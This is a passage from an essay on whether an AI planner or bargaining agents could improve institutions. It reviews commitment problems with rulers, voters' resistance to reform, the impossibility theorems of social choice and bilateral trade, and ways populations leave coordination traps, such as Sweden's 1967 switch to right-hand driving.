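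A large payment in advance would solve the second half of the problem, but the gains from better government arrive over many years, and poor citizens can't pay with money they haven't yet earned.

Reputation can sometimes replace a contract. Imagine a ruler who takes 20 a year and values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. This income is worth 200 in total, counting this year. Seizing the harvest brings in 100 once and nothing afterwards, because the citizens go back into hiding, so the ruler does better by keeping the promise. Now add a 20 percent chance each year that a rival will overthrow the ruler, however the ruler behaves. The future income is then worth less, bringing the total to only 71, so the ruler seizes the harvest. In Acemoglu's model, rulers who fear for their position therefore govern worse.

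The threat of removal has the opposite effect when it depends on what the ruler does. If the citizens have a 40 percent chance of stopping a seizure of the harvest by removing the ruler, seizing it is worth only 60 on average, so the ruler keeps the promise even with the rival waiting.

In the model, the more citizens produce, the more there is to steal, so a deal with the ruler that holds when output is modest can collapse when it rises. A tax that discourages work may keep output low enough that the ruler keeps the deal. A planner that didn't understand this might instead recommend a fixed charge per person, the standard way to raise money without discouraging work. People would then work harder, and the ruler would break the deal and take everything. Acemoglu presents this as an implication of the model and doesn't know how much it matters in practice.

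### Students as rulers

*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the theory on 160 students in Argentina. Each ruler was paired with a citizen, though the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The citizen chose how hard to work. The pair had 1 point between them if the citizen did nothing and 2.5 if the citizen worked as hard as possible. Each point was worth about $5.

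The ruler could keep the power to tax away everything the citizen produced or give it up in return for a payment. Before working, the citizen promised a payment, and a ruler who kept the power promised to limit the tax. The computer made these promises binding with a probability that varied between groups.

| Whose promise was binding | Predicted total | Actual total | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
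| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| The ruler's, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| The ruler's, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

Pairs did better when one side could make a reliable promise, even if the ruler had to give up power to benefit from it. But a 25 percent chance of enforcement made no detectable difference. When no promise was binding, people still cooperated more than selfish players would have. Some citizens worked although the ruler could take everything, and a few rulers gave up power and received a payment that the citizen could have withheld.

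In the last group, nearly half the rulers turned down a guaranteed payment. The rulers who accepted received 1.19 points on average. Those who refused had been offered an average of 0.74 and earned 1.02 by staying in power. Many of these deals therefore seem to have failed because the citizen offered too little. A planner acting as a negotiator could help by working out how much a ruler would need to be paid. But the students risked a few dollars, while a real dictator who steps down may risk prison or death.

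### Which improvements a ruler would accept

Some rulers would welcome an advanced planning system. Acemoglu (2006), in *Modeling Inefficient Institutions*, distinguishes three reasons why an elite might choose policies that hold a country back. It may want revenue, so it taxes other people's businesses heavily but still wants them to be productive. It may want cheap labour, so it taxes or restricts rival employers to keep wages down. Acemoglu's example is South Africa's former controls on where black people could move and what jobs they could hold. Or it may fear that other groups will use their wealth to gain political power, so it tries to keep them poor.

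An elite that wants revenue would welcome a plan to double its rivals' output, but one that wants cheap labour or fears competition for power might block the same plan, however well the planner explained it. The planner would have to advise these elites differently. Showing how much richer the country could become would not persuade an elite that fears this growth.

A planner could also help a government collect taxes and spend the money with less waste. In Acemoglu's model, the elite can then take what it wants while doing less damage to the economy, so people may be better off for a time. But control of the government also becomes more valuable, which gives the elite more reason to use force to keep it. A planner could therefore prolong a dictatorship by making it run better.

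### Whether elections solve the problem

Korea and the colonies are evidence about dictatorships and empires. The American economist Donald Wittman argued in a 1989 article, and later in the book *The Myth of Democratic Failure*, that democracies generally choose efficient policies if voters are rational. Suppose a farm subsidy costs taxpayers $150 million but is worth only $100 million to farmers. A rival party could offer the farmers $120 million in cash, save taxpayers $30 million and win votes from both groups. Competition between parties should therefore eliminate wasteful policies, though not necessarily favours to farmers.

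Acemoglu offers some support for this when he notes that government plays a different role in Britain and the United States than in continental Europe, yet their economies perform similarly. But he also points out that Wittman's reasoning hardly depends on elections and could apply to dictatorships, where he thinks the evidence is against it. The farmers also have a reason to refuse an annual cash payment, because a later parliament could cancel it as soon as it needed the money, after they had already given up their subsidy.

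Rational voters can also reject a reform that most of them would come to like. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how this can happen without anyone being powerful, timid or confused. Suppose 100 voters are deciding whether to open their country to trade. Forty work in exporting firms and know they will gain 1 each. The other 60 work in protected industries, where 20 will gain 1 each and 40 will lose 1 each, but nobody knows which of them will gain.

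Each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 and a two-in-three chance of losing 1, so each has an expected loss of 1/3. They vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, even though 60 people would gain from it. A planner that could tell each voter whether they would gain or lose would reverse the result.

The forecast doesn't have to be perfect, but in this example it has to be right more than two thirds of the time to make any difference. If it is right about each of the 60 voters 70 percent of the time, it predicts gains for 14 future winners and 12 future losers. Each of these 26 voters is slightly more likely to gain than to lose, so they all vote yes and the reform passes by 66 votes to 34. If the forecast is right only 60 percent of the time, it predicts gains for 12 winners and 16 losers. These voters are more likely to lose than to gain, so the reform fails as before.

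Forecasts can also sink a reform. Fernandez and Rodrik give a second example, which appears in the table with rounder numbers.

| | Trade reform | Second reform |
|---|---|---|
| Know they will gain | 40 gain 1 | 10 gain 9 |
| Unsure, but will gain | 20 gain 1 | 20 gain 9 |
| Unsure, but will lose | 40 lose 1 | 70 lose 2 |
| Vote without a forecast | 40 to 60 | 100 to 0 |
| Vote with a perfect forecast | 60 to 40 | 30 to 70 |

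In the second case, each uncertain voter expects to gain about 0.44, so everyone votes yes. With a perfect forecast, 70 of them learn that they would lose, and they vote the reform down, although it would have made the country 130 better off in total.

Uncertainty can therefore mislead voters in either direction, but Fernandez and Rodrik argue that over time it favours leaving things as they are. Voters who pass the second reform can repeal it once they see who has lost, but those who reject the trade reform learn nothing and so have no reason to vote differently next time. A reliable planner would remove this status quo bias by telling people beforehand what they could otherwise learn only by trying the reform.

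Removing the bias could still mean losing some good reforms. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a reply to the original article, points out that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities that benefit from it. Once they have moved, they may vote to keep the reform even if they would have rejected it had they known everything at the start. A planner's forecast might prevent such a reform from being tried.

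Fernandez and Rodrik use their theory to explain what happened in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments opened these economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest supporter. These are leading cases of successful reform, so we can't tell from them how often a government that overrides such objections turns out to be wrong. Drivers in a democracy might resist a road toll in the same way, because they can't be sure beforehand how much time it will save them.

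Compensation could rescue the second reform if the 30 winners paid each of the 70 losers 2.5, which would cost the winners less than 6 each. The losers would have some protection against a broken promise because, as the majority, they could repeal the reform. Supporters of the trade reform could also promise to compensate anyone who lost, but afterwards the 60 winners could outvote the 40 losers and stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik note that this possibility can make voters distrust an offer of compensation from the start. A planner can identify who is owed money, but the losers from the trade reform would still lack the votes to make the winners pay.

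### Whether openness would restrain a ruler

Krier, who wants AI agents to bargain on everyone's behalf, accepts Acemoglu's point that a ruler can always break a promise, but suggests two ways to make this harder. The agents' deals would leave a public record of what things are worth, so people could see what a ruler had taken. Governments would also use automation to conduct audits, monitor public spending and look for corruption. In Krier's example, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a private party would have to make a public offer, through an agent, to everyone who would lose access. Secretly bribing an official would still be possible but riskier, because people could compare the official's decision with the public offer, and an automated audit might find the payment.

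An audit could work well against a local official who has to worry about a court, a superior or an election, but it is less likely to work against a ruler who controls the courts. In Acemoglu's model, citizens see exactly how much the ruler takes, yet the ruler holds back only if they can respond by withdrawing their work or removing the ruler from power. An audit helps if it makes such a response more likely.

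English history gives some support to this view. Galiani and colleagues, following the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, recount that English kings before the revolution of 1688 had trouble borrowing because lenders couldn't rely on them to repay, not because the lenders lacked information. The revolution gave Parliament more control over spending, and the king could no longer dissolve Parliament or dismiss judges who displeased him. Later kings also knew that two of their predecessors had lost their thrones.

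Agents might give citizens more power of this kind by helping them organise. Holcombe (2018), in *The Coase Theorem, Applied to Markets and Government*, sees the cost of bargaining as the main difference between the elite and everyone else. The 535 members of the US Congress can make deals with one another and with well-connected lobbyists, while the millions of people who will be made worse off have no practical way to join in. Holcombe agrees with Acemoglu about politics but doesn't think it is an exception to Coase, whose main point was that high transaction costs prevent good deals. If Holcombe is right about the cause, cheap agents could do much good by bringing the public into the negotiations, though the public would still need a way to make the other side keep its promises.

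A ruler could also ban the agents, change the audit rules or use the same technology to find the organisers. The agents' contracts would still depend on the state, so the people who control the state would also control the remedy. Technical devices for making promises binding might reduce that dependence, but the students' failure to respond to a 25 percent chance of enforcement suggests that weak ones may achieve little.

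Krier's proposals therefore look most useful where citizens can already remove a government that cheats them and their main difficulty is detecting the cheating. They are well suited to a city whose officials take bribes for building permits, but an audit would do North Koreans little good until they had the power to act on it.

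## What the impossibility theorems leave a planner

Even where citizens can remove a government that cheats them, a planner still has to turn what many people want into one decision. Several theorems, most of them proved between 1950 and 1990, show that no set of rules for doing this can have every property one might want. The theorems hold however intelligent the planner is, but each depends on conditions that the planner may be able to change with better information, money or force.

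### Ranking options for a group

In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked how well a social choice rule, which turns individual preferences into a collective ranking or decision, could rank three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists what he required:

- The rule can handle any preferences people might have.
- It always produces an ordering, never a cycle.
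- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five requirements. Majority voting can produce a cycle, for example when three residents decide what to build on an empty site.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
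|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Park | School | Clinic |
| Jon | School | Clinic | Park |
| Kim | Clinic | Park | School |

Iris and Kim prefer the park to the school, Iris and Jon prefer the school to the clinic, and Jon and Kim prefer the clinic to the park. Whatever the group builds, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative.

The same rankings illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a rule lets Iris and Jon decide any question on which they agree. They both prefer the school to the clinic, so the group must rank the school above the clinic. If the group also ranks the park above the clinic, Iris gets her way against the other two. If it doesn't, it ranks the clinic at least as high as the park, so it must rank the school above the park, and Jon gets his way against the other two. Arrow's other requirements imply that a person who can prevail like this on one pair of options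 can do so on every pair. In a larger population, everyone together can decide any question on which they all agree, and repeating the argument shrinks the group with that power until one person is left.

A planner that only chooses the order of votes can exploit a cycle. If the residents choose between the park and the school and then put the winner against the clinic, they get the clinic. If the school or the park is left until last instead, that option wins. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies differ in several respects, a series of majority votes can usually lead from any policy to any other. An adviser that controlled the order of votes could therefore have a great deal of power.

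Cycles can't arise if the options lie along a line, such as the amount to spend on a park, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. AI-assisted deliberation might bring people's preferences closer to this pattern, but many disputes involve more than one issue.

A planner could also look at how much people would gain, which rankings leave out. Suppose it could measure this in points.

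| | Park | School | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Jon | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Kim | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Total if Kim's gains count double | 20 | 19 | 22 |

The school has the highest total, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. But adding the points treats a point for Kim as equal to a point for Iris. If Kim is seriously ill and the planner counts her gains double, the clinic wins. With better information, the planner could learn how much relief a clinic would bring Kim, but not how much that relief should count against Iris's enjoyment of a park, which is a value judgement. Using money to measure gains doesn't avoid the judgement, since it gives more weight to people who can afford to pay more. A planner that imposed its own ranking by force would be the kind of dictator that Arrow's conditions rule out.

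None of this prevents a group from leaving a coordination trap, where everyone already prefers the same alternative. Arrow's theorem matters when interests conflict, as they do over the empty site.

### When a false vote pays

Points also give people a reason to exaggerate. If Iris claims that the school is worth 0 to her instead of 9, its total falls to 10 and the park wins with 15. Misstating her preferences can also help her in an ordinary vote. When the park and the school compete first and everyone votes honestly, the final winner is the clinic, her last choice. If she votes for the school in the first round, it wins and then beats the clinic.

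The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a voting system doesn't use chance, can produce at least three outcomes and has no dictator, then a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's version also covers systems that use points or grades.

One proof starts with a voting system in which nobody can ever gain by lying and uses it to rank the options. For each pair, the two options are moved to the top of everyone's ballot, keeping each voter's order between them, and whichever wins is ranked above the other. Doing this for every pair produces a ranking of all the options. This way of ranking meets all of Arrow's requirements except the ban on dictators, so there must be a dictator.

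The theorem doesn't apply when either the options or people's preferences are suitably restricted. With only two options, a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true when the options lie along a line and the median wins. Suppose five residents want to spend $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $90,000 on a park. The median is $30,000, and the resident who wants $60,000 can't raise it by asking for more. If the town used the average, $42,000, that resident could raise it by asking for $150,000. When young doctors are matched to jobs, students can safely list their true order of preference because each cares only about their own job. The theorem's assumption that people might have any preferences about the overall outcome therefore doesn't hold.

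Greater intelligence may worsen this problem if voters have it too, because an AI agent could work out which false vote would help its owner. Payments are another possible solution if people value money in a predictable way, because the planner can charge them for how their answers affect others.

### One buyer and one seller

Even a deal between two people can fail when each has private information. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who might value it more. Each knows only their own valuation, the two valuations are statistically independent, and their possible ranges overlap. They proved that no incentive-compatible mechanism can then make the trade happen whenever the buyer values the object more, unless it forces someone to take part or receives money from outside.

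Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The value exceeds the cost half the time, by an average of 1/3, so a perfect mechanism would produce an expected gain of 1/6.

A perfect mechanism is impossible because buyers and sellers would have to gain more than trade creates for honesty to be worthwhile. A buyer with a value of 0.61 who claims 0.60 would trade 60 percent of the time and gain 0.01 more from each trade than a buyer whose value really was 0.60. An honest buyer with a value of 0.61 must therefore expect to gain about 0.006 more than one with a value of 0.60, or lying would be more profitable. Adding up these differences from 0 upwards shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also gain an average of 1/6, so the two sides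 together need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism fills this gap with outside money. The buyer pays the seller's stated cost, and the seller receives the buyer's stated value. If the value is 0.7 and the cost is 0.4, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.7 and the planner adds the missing 0.3. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both do best by telling the truth, and they trade whenever the value exceeds the cost. But the subsidy equals the whole gain from every trade, or 1/6 on average, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The buyer and seller could also collude by claiming a value of 1 and a cost of 0, then share a subsidy of 1.

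Without a subsidy, the best mechanism lets the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The expected gain is then 9/64, about 84 percent of the maximum. A simple game can achieve this: each side proposes a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.45 asks for 0.55. They don't trade, even though any price between 0.45 and 0.6 would have suited both.

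| Rule | Trade happens when | Chance of trade | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, with a subsidy of 1/6 | Value exceeds cost | 50% | 0.167 |
| Best rule without a subsidy | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Value is above 1/2 and cost below it | 25% | 0.125 |
| Broker who maximises profit | Value exceeds cost by at least 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 |

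The fixed price requires only a yes or no from each side, and it does well for something so simple. The broker halves the gains, which is a reason to care whom a planner works for.

Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the theorem as a choice of what to give up. A designer can accept some lost trades, pay a subsidy, force people to take part or stop requiring truthful reports. Dropping the truthfulness requirement doesn't help if both sides act in their own interest, because Myerson and Satterthwaite show how to reproduce the results of any equilibrium of any bargaining game with a mechanism in which both sides report honestly. The designer asks both sides for their true figures, works out how each would have played the game, and carries out the outcome. The limits on such mechanisms therefore apply to haggling too, however quickly AI agents do it.

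Better information can remove the obstacle without a subsidy if it shows that the seller's highest possible cost is below the buyer's lowest possible value. If a planner can establish that the cost is below 0.4 and the value is above 0.5, both sides gain from trading at 0.45. The planner can also remove the obstacle by force. Economists have designed self-financing mechanisms that lead people to report their figures honestly and produce efficient outcomes, but the planner would have to compel some people to take part because, knowing their own figures, they would expect to lose.

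*Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best unsubsidised mechanism secures at least half of the possible gains when the buyer's and seller's valuations are independent, and that in some cases it can secure barely more than half. Earlier work had established only that the guaranteed share was between 32 and 74 percent. There may be no such guarantee when each side's value depends on what the other knows. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) explains that the seller may infer from the buyer's willingness to accept that the object is worth keeping.

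The theorem also changes the lesson of Coase's example of the workshop and its neighbour, because the starting rights can affect whether the workshop pollutes, as well as who pays, even when negotiating takes no time or effort. Suppose the filter costs $200 a month and the fumes do $280 of harm, but each side knows only that the other's figure is between $0 and $400. By the result for the buyer and seller, the best voluntary rule would change the existing arrangement only for a gain of at least $100. Fitting the filter would gain only $80, so the fumes continue if the workshop has the right to pollute. They stop if the neighbour has a right to clean air. McKelvey and Page found in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2000) that in a class of cases like this the most efficient mechanism is always biased towards the status quo.

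Having more traders helps when the goods are ordinary. With many buyers and sellers, no one person has much influence on the price, so each has little to gain by misstating a value. A method devised by the economist Preston McAfee finds the efficient set of trades and, if necessary, cancels the least valuable one to set prices that give traders no reason to misstate their values. In a market with thousands of traders, losing that one trade makes a trivial difference.

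### Many owners, each with a veto

Larger numbers have the opposite effect when everyone must agree to a single decision. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision of this kind, where each person alone knows what the project is worth to them. They proved that if these values are independent, under mild conditions the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows the project is worthwhile.

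A version of Krier's bargaining club of homeowners shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each owner's lowest acceptable payment is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20,000, and the developer would pay up to $15,000 per owner. The building is worthwhile if the owners' minimums average less than $15,000. The table compares the chance that the building is worthwhile with the highest chance of approval under any voluntary scheme in which the developer doesn't expect to lose money.

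| Number of owners | Building is worthwhile | Club approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 40% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 0.3% |

By the same reasoning as for the buyer and seller, getting the owners to report their true minimums costs an average of twice those minimums. The developer's $15,000 is therefore enough only if the minimums average $7,500 or less across the projects that the club approves. Two owners' minimums will often average that little, but the average among 50 owners is nearly always close to $10,000, so a club that size has to turn down almost every project.

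An owner's only reason not to exaggerate is that doing so might prevent the deal. With two owners that is a real risk, but with 50, one owner's answer hardly affects the outcome, so everyone can safely ask for close to $20,000. An agent that negotiated in a fraction of a second would face the same incentives, and a more intelligent one would recognize them sooner.

In *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, Lehrer and Neeman (2000) extended the result to people whose values and information are related, as long as distant members of the group are nearly independent. They studied schemes that treat everyone's answers the same way. In a large group, the outcome of any such scheme hardly depends on what people want. The scheme either changes almost nothing or makes some people worse off against their will.

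Oil fields seem to fit this pattern. Several companies often drill into the same field, and they would waste less by running it as a single unit. The industry generally agreed that this was efficient, but Lehrer and Neeman cite research by the economists Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins showing that as many as 60 percent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were still not completely unified in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery. In Libecap's case studies of American property reforms, change was slower when more parties were involved and when they were less certain of one another's gains and losses. That supports the theorem, though a few case studies aren't enough to distinguish false claims from honest disagreement about how much oil each company had.

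A subsidy of $5,000 per owner would solve the homeowners' problem, because the club could then offer everyone $20,000 and all would accept, but the total subsidy would grow with the number of owners. Overriding the owners who object would be cheaper. If the club could approve the building by majority vote and pay everyone $15,000, about three quarters of owners would be happy to accept, and the rest would lose up to $5,000 each. A town does much the same when it uses tax money to build a road that some residents don't want.

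Some difficulties remain even with compulsion. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015), in *Public-Good Provision in Large Economies*, showed that a large society can provide a public good efficiently and balance its budget, because no individual can change the outcome by lying. But coalitions can still block the efficient choice. AI agents that helped people find allies would make these coalitions easier to form.

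### If the planner needn't ask

A planner that could infer each homeowner's minimum from their messages, purchases and past decisions would escape these theorems, because the information would no longer be private. It could offer each owner that amount or slightly more, and the building would go ahead whenever it was worthwhile. One owner might receive $2,000 and a neighbour $18,000. The developer would keep nearly all of the gain unless the planner shared it, so owners would have a strong reason to seem more attached to their view than they were.

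The inference doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a new streetlight is worth $10 to some residents and nothing to others, and the town wants those who benefit to pay for it. Anyone who claims not to benefit must bet on the planner's guess about them. They win money if the guess matches their claim and lose money if it doesn't. The planner can set the stakes so that honest people break even on average, while someone who lies to avoid paying loses $10 on average.

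| How often the guess is right | Win if the guess agrees | Lose if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $245 | $255 |
| 60% | $20 | $30 |
| 90% | $1.25 | $11.25 |

Better inference about what people value makes it much easier to get them to report it honestly. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) applied a similar idea in the laboratory. They used brain scans to estimate how much people valued a shared benefit. By combining these estimates with specially designed rules, they overcame the theoretical obstacle to funding it.

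The guess can also come from other people's answers. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders know something about one another that the seller doesn't. They identified the conditions under which the seller can earn as much on average as if it knew what every bidder would pay. If neighbours tend to value a streetlight similarly, for example, the planner can use one neighbour's answer as its guess about the next. In theory, even a slight correlation is enough, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on their assumption that values are independent.

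A slight correlation calls for bets like those in the first row, where a resident risks $255 over a $10 streetlight. The method fails if people dislike risk or can't afford to lose, as *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) notes in describing earlier work. Neeman (2004) adds that neighbours can defeat such bets by agreeing on their answers. Neeman also objects that the bets can separate a resident who benefits from the streetlight from one who doesn't only if the two have different expectations about their neighbours' answers. If their expectations are the same, they will value every bet equally.

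*Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals* (Tang, Tao and Wang, 2026) models a seller with an AI estimate of what a buyer would pay. The estimate is either exactly right or a random guess, and the buyer knows which but the seller doesn't. If the seller chooses at random between charging the estimate and charging the ordinary price, it can guarantee only half of the best possible revenue in each case. If it keeps the estimate secret, it can guarantee about 82 percent.

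One such scheme offers a discount to buyers who correctly guess the estimate. A buyer who has told a chatbot everything can name the estimate because they know it equals their true value, while a buyer who has kept their data private can't. The seller can thus charge the first buyer everything the object is worth to them, leaving that buyer with no gain, and still earn at least half of the ordinary revenue if the estimate is a random guess.

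People are likely to respond by changing what they reveal. In a laboratory experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) gave participants a music player that recommended songs. Those who learned that the system mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who learned that it mainly measured listening time. The participants stood to gain only better songs, while homeowners with thousands of dollars at stake might complain about every new building in case it influenced a planner. As with other predictions that change behaviour, old records wouldn't show how much they would do this.

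Behaviour may also be a poor guide to what people would want if they knew more. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) considers a planner with no concern for cost who deals with people unsure what would suit them. The paper proposes paying these people to learn, by rewarding them for gathering information that predicts other people's answers. A planner that only watched would not encourage them to learn. It might correctly infer that a resident does not want a clinic, but miss that the resident has never considered falling ill.

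Consent is a separate problem, because a homeowner with a right to refuse keeps that right even if a planner correctly predicts the price they would accept. The planner respects the right if it makes an offer and waits for an answer, but treating the prediction as agreement amounts to force. *Visibly Fair Mechanisms* (2025) also points out that asking for people's preferences is often part of an institution's purpose. Residents may accept a decision they dislike because they had a say in it, and they can correct a form more easily than an inference they have never seen.

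Privacy is another objection, because a planner able to find the lowest price a homeowner would accept could also find their politics and illnesses. One way to collect less data, described in Caltech's account of the brain-scan study, is to scan only a sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway to see whether it is worth building. That could inform the decision, but it wouldn't show how much each person should pay.

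For ordinary trades, a planner can secure a substantial share of the possible gains with very little data. *Single-Sample Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Peng and Shin, 2026) examines brokers who know only one past valuation for each side. If buyers and sellers are alike on average, a planner that posts a single past valuation as the price secures at least half of the possible gains. A broker who uses two past valuations and keeps the difference between them secures at least 29 percent. Hajiaghayi and colleagues conclude that online marketplaces could arrange good trades without invasive data collection.

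### Where more computing helps

Faster computers or better algorithms can overcome some obstacles. In a pool of 10,000 kidney patients, each with an incompatible donor, there are about 330 billion possible three-way exchanges, and no known method for choosing the best combination is always fast. Yet in 2007 the computer scientists David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm published an algorithm that could find the best set of exchanges in realistic pools of that size. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier.

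An auction of 40 building permits is hard because there are about a trillion possible packages, and a company may value a package at more than the sum of its parts. More computing power helps the auctioneer find the best way to divide the permits. It can also help the companies. Nobody can write down a trillion prices, but a software agent could work out the value of any package the auctioneer asked about.

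Computing power can also affect whether participants have a reason to be honest. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism sets prices by calculating the best outcome with and without each participant. If the computer finds only a nearly best outcome, the prices may be slightly wrong, and a participant may gain by lying. The computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen found that most reasonable shortcuts have this problem. A planner that can find the true best outcome restores the reason to be honest, although it still has to fund the subsidy.

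Lehrer and Neeman considered only schemes that ignore who gave which answer, partly because, they argued, tracking every person's position relative to everyone else would probably take too much computing in a large group. A million people form about 500 billion pairs, which is now a manageable amount of data. A capable planner might therefore use schemes that their theorem doesn't cover. It would still need to know what each person believes about particular neighbours, which Lehrer and Neeman think is much harder to learn than statistics about the whole group.

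Better computers can also remove a protection against dishonest voting. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some voting systems, finding a false vote that benefits the voter can be too hard for any known method in the worst case. They suggested that this difficulty might keep people honest in practice, despite Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. An algorithm that usually found such a vote would defeat this protection, and if every voter had access to one, it would help those trying to distort the result as much as it helped the planner.

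### Which explanation the theorems support

The theorems give the most support to the costly-bargaining view, but they identify private information as the obstacle. Krier and Coase emphasised transaction costs, which AI agents could greatly reduce. Myerson, Satterthwaite, Mailath and Postlewaite assumed no transaction costs and found that deals still fail, because people have to be paid to reveal what they know. The result applies most clearly to institutions that need the consent of many people with uncertain and conflicting stakes, such as an oil field with dozens of leaseholders. It is much less of a problem for a school class whose parents all want to delay smartphones, since nobody needs compensation.

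The theorems give narrower support to the dispersed-knowledge view. They show why people may mislead a planner about things they already know, but they don't address Lavoie's claim that some knowledge arises only through competition. They would also have less force against a planner that could infer people's preferences.

Arrow's theorem and the other impossibility theorems rule out a perfect design, but the missing-design view requires only an improvement on the current arrangement. If a town has no way to arrange a certain kind of trade, a mechanism that secures half of the possible gains would be a large improvement.

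Nobody in these models is powerful or corrupt, so the theorems are no evidence for the entrenched-power view. Yet the easiest remedy when a large group holds vetoes is to remove them, and anyone who can remove homeowners' vetoes for a good project can also do so for a bad one.

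## How populations move from one equilibrium to another

People stay on the old file format because they are in a coordination trap, each waiting for the others to switch, and not because someone is blocking the change, as a homeowner with a veto could. Even after a planner has identified the better equilibrium, it still has to get people there, and some methods fail.

### Waiting for an accident

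Populations sometimes move without help, as they do in the 1993 model by Mailath and colleagues and a similar one published the same year by the economist Peyton Young. In both models, the move starts with random mistakes. A person who makes a mistake alone soon corrects it, but if enough people happen to make the same mistake at the same time, they pass the critical mass and the rest follow.

Suppose ten people use the old format, and each has a 1 percent chance every day of using the new one by mistake. The critical mass is one third, so four of them have to make this mistake on the same day for the group to switch. That happens about once in 500,000 days, or 1,400 years. Switching back would take seven simultaneous mistakes, which happen about once in 2.3 billion years. Over a long enough period, the group spends nearly all its time with the new format. For ten farmers choosing between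 wells and the canal, nine would have to join the canal by accident, but only three would have to leave it, so in the long run they would mostly use wells.

With 100 people instead of ten, 34 would have to make a mistake on the same day, and the average wait would be a 42-digit number of days. The prediction also depends on people making mistakes equally often under both formats. If they experimented much more after adopting the new format than before, the old one could prevail in the long run.

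The wait can be far shorter if people care mainly about what a few neighbours do, because a handful of colleagues can switch and support one another. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, found that an innovation spreads widely through any network in fewer than 80 revision periods on average if people choose wrongly at least 5 percent of the time and the innovation is worth at least 150 percent more than the status quo. Under these conditions, the spread doesn't depend on a rare coincidence. The new file format is worth only 100 percent more than the old one, so this result doesn't apply to it.

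When several conventions compete from the start, an inferior one may take hold first and last indefinitely. The simulations in *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) suggest that the shape of the social network affects how likely the best convention is to prevail. A planner would therefore have the most influence early on. Once a convention is established, the planner has to deliberately produce the coincidence needed to displace it.

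### A date everyone knows

The most direct way to move a population to another equilibrium is to have everyone switch at once. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although people in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. Parliament voted for a change, and the government set the date for Sunday 3 September. Shortly before five in the morning, the few drivers allowed on the roads stopped, crossed to the other side and waited until five. Workers had prepared about 360,000 road signs. Accidents fell at first because people drove unusually carefully, but returned to normal within about two years.

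Sweden couldn't have switched to driving on the right gradually, because having a quarter of drivers on the right would be worse than having everyone on the left or everyone on the right. The switch was also unpopular, and in a 1955 referendum 83 percent had voted to stay on the left. But when it took effect on 3 September 1967, even those voters had an excellent reason to drive on the right, because they expected everyone else to. The government needed its authority to choose the date and pay for the signs, but hardly needed it to make people comply.

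Setting a date works this well only if nobody gains by being the exception, as Bill and Rose would with their caps. People also have to know that everyone else has heard about the date, and a national government with a publicity budget can ensure this more easily than a group of parents can.

### Opinions people hide

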